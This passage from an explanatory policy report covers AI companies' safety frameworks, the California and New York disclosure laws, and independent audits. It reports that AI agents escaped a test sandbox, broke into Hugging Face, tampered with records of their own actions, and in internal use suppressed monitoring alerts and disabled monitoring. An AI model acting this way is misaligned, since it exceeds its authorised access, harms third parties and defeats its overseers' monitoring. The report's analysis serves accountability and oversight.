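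The graders measured companies against good practice, not ordinary practice, so an overall C+ also isn't a finding that a company took too little care. The ranking is more useful than the grades because it gives a rough idea of what is normal. The most worrying results are the ones that apply to nearly every company, as with the tugs' missing radios. No company had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished their tests only after "some period of broad internal use", and none of the others disclosed how outside testing related to internal use.

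### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a narrower promise about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model as needed in two situations:

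1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, in which case it must first make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, in which case it must be at least as careful as they are.

Suppose instead that Anthropic and two competitors are about equally advanced, and one of the competitors is careless. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. A promise to slow down would be most valuable in this sort of race. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

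Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If one developer pauses and the rest don't, the least careful ones set the pace. Test results were also less clear than the company had hoped, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. And some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments, may be impossible for one company to achieve.

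Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more candid reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

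The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. One of the Index's graders wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic changed the policy openly and before its models reached the higher levels. It also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Still, Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that its rivals might not stop, and a promise to pause is worth little if the company drops it when pausing gets expensive.

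The new policy may also make Anthropic's legal position worse. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt separately from those it thinks the whole industry needs to keep catastrophic risk low. The company says it can't commit to the second set alone. If it trains a highly capable model without those safeguards and something goes badly wrong, a court will have Anthropic's own list of the safeguards it thought necessary. This could matter soon, since Anthropic may be close to having such a model.

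In May 2025, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its "ASL-3" security standard, the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into force. The company said the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risks the standard was meant to address. That may be right, but it's a bad habit to relax a standard just before having to meet it.

### Rivals, executives and the final say

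OpenAI's framework also lets it loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The conditions are fairly strict: OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. If every company followed the last condition, they couldn't keep loosening their safeguards in response to each other, since they can't each be more protective than the others. But there is no agreed measure of how protective a company is, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether it met that condition.

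The Index's graders found that Google DeepMind had effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. By summer 2026, then, the industry's custom had shifted from promising to stop towards promising to stop if others do. A court following *The T.J. Hooper* wouldn't have to accept that custom as reasonable care.

Critics also complain that executives can overrule their safety staff. OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group, can reject its advice, and can decide without it. The company answers that a safety committee of its board oversees these decisions and that the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" usually make the final decision. The Index's graders couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted.

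Like the head of an AI company, the head of an airline can overrule the safety department, but can't overrule a regulator who grounds the planes. AI companies mostly lack that outside check, so it matters more who has the final say inside the company.

### Did these releases break the rules?

Gallagher, who works for the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, describes several disputed releases. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI hadn't put in place the safeguards against misbehaviour its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also act independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test whether a model can do this.

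The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading, since its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy. But its list of required safeguards doesn't make long-range autonomy a condition. The safeguards are required at the High level whenever the company uses the model internally on a large scale. The critics' reading is therefore better, and a company that can't test for an ability shouldn't assume that its model lacks it.

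Google had a similar dispute the same month. It released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the old evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later said Google had done additional safety tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher suspects users had been getting the new model all along, but that isn't proven.

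The case against xAI is clearer. Its August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had given dishonest answers 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49%, just under the limit.

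xAI's breach is easy to identify because the company set a numerical threshold of 50 and the result was 71.9. OpenAI and Google can argue about what "ambiguous" or "material" means in their own commitments. Critics are right to want measurable thresholds, but a company that publishes one is easier to catch breaking it than rivals with vaguer commitments. The company may also start training its models to pass the test.

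Companies have also released models with no safety document at all:

- Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It said the first release was experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.
- xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. An adviser to the company said that it had tested for dangerous abilities. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless", and added that other developers' practices had problems too but that they at least did something.

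GPT-4.1 is the least serious of these cases, because OpenAI already had more capable models on the market. Grok 4 is the most serious, because xAI presented it as the most intelligent model in the world.

### When companies held back

Companies have also shown restraint. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, which many researchers thought was excessive. In July 2025 it postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models for more safety tests, because it couldn't recall the weights once they were public. Anthropic also held back its first Claude model and Mythos Preview.

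Safety frameworks seem to be part of the reason companies have strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic's framework led it to adopt stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025. OpenAI's framework led it to do the same the following month, as its models approached the framework's "High" capability level in biology.

These decisions cost the companies money, which suggests that they care about other things too. But the decisions mostly concern public release. Holding back a product doesn't protect people whose computers it might attack during testing, which is when the worst accidents of 2026 happened.

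### Which departures are gross?

The strongest case for a gross departure from reasonable care is against xAI. It broke a limit a week after publishing it, launched its flagship model without safety documents, and, according to the Index's graders, showed no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The graders also cited reports that people had used Grok on a large scale to make sexual images of real people, including minors. xAI restricted the tool after regulators objected. Other companies had been taking basic precautions against such images for years, so xAI fell short of industry custom as well as its own promises.

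DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had no published safety framework by mid-2026, although Mistral and Z.ai had promised one in Seoul. The right amount of care depends on the danger, and a company whose models are well behind the frontier can reasonably do less. This defense is stronger for Mistral than for the Chinese developers, which publish the weights of some of the best open models and can't take them back. DeepSeek and Alibaba may be relying on Chinese regulators, as Z.ai does. If any of the four skipped testing for biological weapons risk and released a model that could help a novice build such a weapon, that would be a gross departure from reasonable care, and outsiders can't tell whether this has already happened.

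On this evidence, Google DeepMind and Meta seem to fall short of the ideal but not of reasonable care. Google's late documents and changing explanations are poor practice, but it tests its models and has a fairly detailed safety framework. Meta's practices are weaker but improving, and its accident in the summer involved a contractor's mistake.

Anthropic has the best overall record of the nine companies. Its retreat on pausing is disappointing, but it isn't a gross departure from reasonable care, because Anthropic promises about as much as its competitors. Its testing accidents are more serious. Checking that a test is offline is an easy precaution, like putting a radio on a tug, so failing to check was negligent. It wasn't reckless, because the staff thought the connection was closed.

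OpenAI is the hardest company to judge. Its published practices are among the best, and it handled Astra much more carefully than anything it had done before. But on 7 July it restarted hacking tests with incomplete monitoring, days after its agents had broken into one of its own services. Its own framework had described this danger, and a short delay would have been a very small burden. Unlike most of OpenAI's other practices, that decision could fairly be called a gross departure from reasonable care.

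## What disclosure can do

Outsiders can judge OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests on 7 July 2026 only because OpenAI later published the date. It may not have been legally required to do so. California already had a law on reporting serious AI incidents, but the state's emergency office decided that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't qualify as one.

Disclosure means giving people outside a company information about its models or conduct that they couldn't otherwise get. Those people may be the general public or a few officials. Companies can disclose their plans, evidence about their models, and their accidents. Employees can disclose things the company would rather keep quiet.

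### What readers can learn from it

A published plan is useful mainly for catching a company that breaks it, as xAI did with its limit on dishonest answers. But a plan doesn't show whether the company is following it, and OpenAI's written warning about sandbox escapes didn't prevent one.

The evidence in system cards and risk reports lets a reader compare a model with its predecessor and check whether the company's conclusion follows from its tests, but the reader can't see tests that the company never ran or chose to leave out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that good scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

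Incident reports let other companies look for the same fault. They can also alert the company that caused the problem, as Hugging Face's announcement helped to do for OpenAI.

The number of reports is much less informative. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents in a year. One monitors its models well and notices 80 incidents, while the other notices 10. If both report every incident they notice, the better-monitored company looks eight times as dangerous. A lack of reports is even less informative. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that other developers might have had similar incidents without revealing them, and Meta reported one soon afterwards.

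Employees can reveal that a company's public account is incomplete or wrong. But most see only part of the company, and readers can't easily weigh anonymous claims, such as those made in November about dangerous unreleased models. Companies can also discourage employees from speaking. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and warned that those who refused could lose their shares. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

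### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have required annual outside audits. New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

In Europe, the AI Act sets binding duties, and the July 2025 code of practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

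| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Developers that offer a model with "systemic risk" in the EU, presumed above 10^25 operations |
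| What the public sees | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with more detail in the framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
| What only officials see | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
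| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Unreleased models | Covered, but few incidents qualify | Covered, but few incidents qualify | Mostly not covered until they reach the market |

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could therefore allege that OpenAI had broken the law.

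The penalties are small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and a company with annual sales of $50 billion takes in that much in about 11 minutes. Legislators made concessions to pass the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and let companies keep their risk assessments of internal models from the public.

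New York's law is a little stricter than California's. It requires companies to describe their safeguards "in detail", while California requires them to describe only their approach. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November, and large developers must register with a new office by 1 January. The New York State Senate's text lets that office share companies' summaries of internal risks with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows such sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees.

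SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, the federal government or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking SB 53. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports.

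Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, and the law doesn't protect anyone for going to a journalist. An engineer on another team who comes across something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worries people at AI companies is legal.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

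SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, none of which occurred at Hugging Face: an injury or death after someone gets hold of a model's weights, an injury or death from loss of control, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

The fourth kind doesn't require harm, but a model must use deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident arguably did not meet these conditions.

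They thought it was debatable whether the agents had engaged in deception, because the agents might just have used every means available. The last condition looked hardest to meet, since the incident was far from mass injury. KQED instead gave the test exclusion as a reason the law didn't apply. Arnold and Llerena's reading is better on that point, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI and attack a real company.

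On 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI's technical report, published 16 days later, showed that agents had tampered with records of their own actions, which strengthens the case for deception. The state had therefore ruled on the incident before it had some of the most relevant facts. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a company may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law applies, even though a report is meant to find out what happened.

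If OpenAI's 15 days to tell the state had started on 20 July, when the two companies matched their evidence, it would have had until 4 August. It told the public on 21 July, so the deadline wasn't the problem. A legally adequate report could have been very short. California requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether internal use was involved, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. New York will require the same, according to IRMI, an insurance information company.

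European law has a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and that the research model mainly responsible for the attack was never put on the market. It is less clear whether the duty applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, because OpenAI had given it to selected partners in June.

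A later discovery looks closer to what California's legislators had in mind. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, writes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents in internal use were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened during ordinary work, not a test. It may have met SB 53's fourth definition, but the public can't find out whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

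In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly count. The administrator-level break-in at OpenAI a few days earlier probably wouldn't, because the victim wasn't a third party, even though it was the best warning anyone had. In November, researchers still listed fuller incident reporting among California's needs.

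### Should verification or evidence come first?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a guide to carrying out SB 53, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It starts from the evidence dilemma of whether governments should act early or wait for proof. In its approach, the state lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those precautions. Officials then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use the findings to write better rules. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto.

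So far, California has trusted AI developers more than it has checked them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Even a formal investigation can be slow. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Seven weeks later, he alleged in a complaint that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

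Ziosi and colleagues agree that California needs better ways to test companies' claims. After doing this work, some contributors joined organizations with an interest in the outcome. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

Cotra thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company makes claims that cover all the important questions. Scientists also don't have settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape control. So companies and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

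Cotra expects three benefits:

- Rival companies could copy one another's safety methods. They mostly learn about these from public documents, since law and custom make it hard to share details privately, and today's documents rarely go into enough detail.
- Outside scientists could help to set safety standards. They have less to gain than company employees from going fast.
- Readers could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, because they could check the reasoning instead of trusting a verdict.

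METR, where Cotra works, tried to do this in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It published its methods and much of its evidence, but not its code or prompts.

Both sides want more evidence and expect it to lead to stricter standards. They differ on the order, and to some extent on who should see the evidence. California relies on officials to check claims, and under SB 53, companies send assessments of their internal models to a state office in confidence. That may help the state, but it doesn't inform the scientists or rival companies that Cotra wants to reach.

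Cotra is right that nobody can currently verify a claim that the risk of losing control is low. But some narrower claims can be checked now. An inspector with access to OpenAI's records could check whether it monitors reinforcement learning as it has promised, and whether staff keep to its 30-minute limit for dealing with serious alerts. California doesn't have to wait for a science of AI control before it checks whether companies do what they say, although a company could pass every such check and still be dangerous.

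### Objections to disclosure

Companies often say that disclosure would give away trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact documents for this reason, as long as they describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. This protects real secrets, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company is hiding something embarrassing instead.

The objection is stronger for information that is valuable to competitors, such as a good training method, than for information that isn't, such as the date staff ignored an alert. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants companies to be required to publish the full record of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Those records could contain both kinds of information, so it would make sense to give them to a regulator first.

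Disclosure could also help attackers, who could use an exact account of how agents escaped against anyone running the same software. Security researchers handle this well by telling the software's maker first and publishing after a fix is available, typically within about 90 days. That doesn't work as well for biology, where nobody can issue a fix, so some test details should probably stay secret permanently. In both cases, a company can still disclose that an incident happened.

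Critics also complain that these laws create paperwork without making anyone safer, and parts of SB 53 deserve that criticism. A smaller developer's report only has to include details like the developer's web address, the model's release date and the languages it supports, none of which would help anyone prevent a catastrophe. Even an excellent report is useless unless a reader can act on it, and SB 53 doesn't let any official stop a dangerous model. But good disclosure can give courts, customers and legislators a reason to act. Bonta's case against OpenAI would be much weaker without what OpenAI has published or admitted.

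That case also illustrates the most serious objection, that companies will learn to say less. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents over 80 times, and other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that the figure is now in the complaint against it. SB 53 makes this worse because it requires developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use but sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule rewards companies for assessing less.

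Something similar happened in medicine after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons and hospitals avoided sicker patients, who then fared worse.

The best remedy is to require a minimum amount of testing and monitoring, so that a company can't avoid bad news by not looking for it. Governments can also reward honesty. For example, American pilots who promptly report accidentally breaking a rule usually escape a penalty. An AI law could do the same for minor incidents, but it shouldn't protect a company that knowingly took a serious risk.

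Finally, disclosure might push rivals to go faster. The race model partly supports this worry, since knowing how capable rivals are can make teams less careful. Most of the danger comes from disclosing what unreleased models can do, because companies already advertise the abilities of the models they sell. If describing a failed safeguard would reveal what an unreleased model can do, a confidential report to the government is a reasonable compromise.

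### Has disclosure changed how companies behave?

There is little direct evidence. The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025. The fall is partly due to harder criteria, and the researchers had also changed which companies they covered. All three scores came before SB 53 took effect, and they cover matters such as data and energy use as well as safety.

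The results of SB 53 are mostly hidden or unknown. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported. In February, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law allowed this because a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives its reasons. Anthropic did both, which let critics argue with it in detail, but Anthropic didn't restore the promise.

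The disclosure of the summer's incidents is more encouraging. Three major developers described their accidents within three weeks of one another. But they had no clear legal duty to do so, and they may be less forthcoming now that one of them faces a lawsuit.

California's emergency office must publish its first count of critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. The count won't name the companies involved, and it will leave out the attack on Hugging Face unless the office changes its position on the threshold.

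## What independent review can do

AI companies can't safely publish some of the best evidence about their models, because it would help criminals or competitors. They can show it in confidence to outsiders, who can then tell the public what they concluded. Independent review means an assessment by people the company doesn't own or govern, and doesn't pay to reach a particular result. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the reviewer, so they need to know the terms of the review as well as its conclusions.

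### Five questions to ask about a review

Companies use the word "independent" for very different arrangements. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who chooses the reviewer? A company that chooses its own can choose a lenient one.
2. Who pays? Even a reviewer on a fixed fee may want the company to hire them again.
3. What may the reviewer see? Nobody can find a fault in records they never get.
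4. Who edits the report? A right to remove trade secrets is much less dangerous than a right to block publication.
5. What follows from a bad finding? If nothing does, a company can welcome reviewers and ignore them.

In other industries, who chooses and pays the auditor has a measurable effect on audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder, because an AI model's tendency to deceive people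 is much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney.

### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for reviewing AI companies. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with the law, its own policies and good practice elsewhere. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

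They would also audit the whole company, because an audit of one product can miss a more dangerous model that the company uses internally. For example, even an excellent audit of the models OpenAI was selling in July 2026 would have missed the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

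| Level | Duration | What auditors get | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious failures in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across the company | Sloppy practices, cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs |
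| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating |

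At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. In an AAL-2 audit, they could therefore find good evidence of negligence, such as a safety policy that staff don't follow. They would be less likely to find that executives knew of a danger and hid it. Showing that would usually take an AAL-3 audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. When they wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was practical. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 with investment soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the parties don't trust each other, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

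Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A frontier developer can easily afford any of these. Confidentiality is a better reason to hesitate, because an auditor with full access to several rivals would know secrets worth billions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises and devices, as advisers often do when one company considers buying another.

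### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Wijk and colleagues took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. This seems acceptable, since the credits went toward the analysis itself.

The terms of the investigation were more restrictive in other ways. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. They also agreed to cover only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first unauthorised messages in May and the agents' later break-ins at OpenAI. The investigators agreed not to assess how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how good its planned fixes were.

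Whether OpenAI was reckless depends largely on those excluded matters. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before its release, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job. So the public still relies mostly on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew on 27 June and how they came to restart the tests on 7 July.

The investigators were originally going to spend only two days at OpenAI. They worked with about 285 records of agents' runs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a much fuller set of 1,196 records for the last visit. Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" at that point (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). OpenAI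 deserves credit for inviting them back, but a good investigation shouldn't depend on the company's goodwill.

The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would do the same thing in a slightly different situation.

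Three people couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 records. If each had worked ten hours a day for six days, they would have had about eight minutes per record, and a record of a million tokens takes about 50 hours to read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol made errors, tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and could have misled them without their noticing.

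OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning over 100 times, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations. But the investigators could tell readers when a redaction mattered to their conclusions, which is an important protection because it stops a company from removing the worst finding without readers knowing.

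A subtler pressure came from the investigators themselves. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to soften their criticism.

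Jackson and Ford praise the investigators but criticize the arrangement, in which the company that let its models escape decided who would investigate, what they would see, and what to do about the findings. Wijk and colleagues call their investigation an excellent precedent, but one of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote afterwards that the world shouldn't have to rely on companies volunteering. These views are compatible, because the investigation produced the best independent account of what the agents did but did little to show whether OpenAI had taken enough care.

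METR had already said that a full investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risks

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports assessing how dangerous its models currently are. In the August 2026 report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means AI models acting on aims their developers don't want.

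In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably "low", mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

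The favourable verdict is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. A model that is safe because it isn't very capable gets less safe as it improves, and METR published its review on 20 October, more than three months after the period it covered. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models by then could manage tasks about 1.8 times as long as they could at the end of that period.

The terms were weak too. Anthropic chose METR and had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments didn't change their conclusions. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find weak arguments and missing evidence, but not an incident that Anthropic had failed to write down.

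An unfavorable review can still have consequences. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. That would improve Anthropic's argument but wouldn't necessarily make the models safer.

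METR got much better access for two reports it published in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the August report and a large amount of other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

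The second November report was the study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence and describe in general terms what was missing. Deeper access probably made METR's verdict better informed, but readers had to take more of it on trust. That makes it even more important that the reviewer doesn't depend on the company.

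### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company have a team of these evaluators to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would go ahead whatever its rivals did.

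In October, Anthropic began giving six people from METR access to its offices and internal systems. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. This is a clear improvement on the earlier review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

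Preparing for outside review had already done some good, since a company may search more carefully when it knows that someone else will look. Anthropic found the fourth of Claude's break-ins after August, when it was gathering records to share with METR and noticed a set that its July search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

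Other companies have promised more than they have done. In September, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all publicly supported embedding outsiders. OpenAI announced a plan for outside assessments during training but did not name a partner.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, sets a useful standard for these promises. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Their five conditions are:

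- Companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
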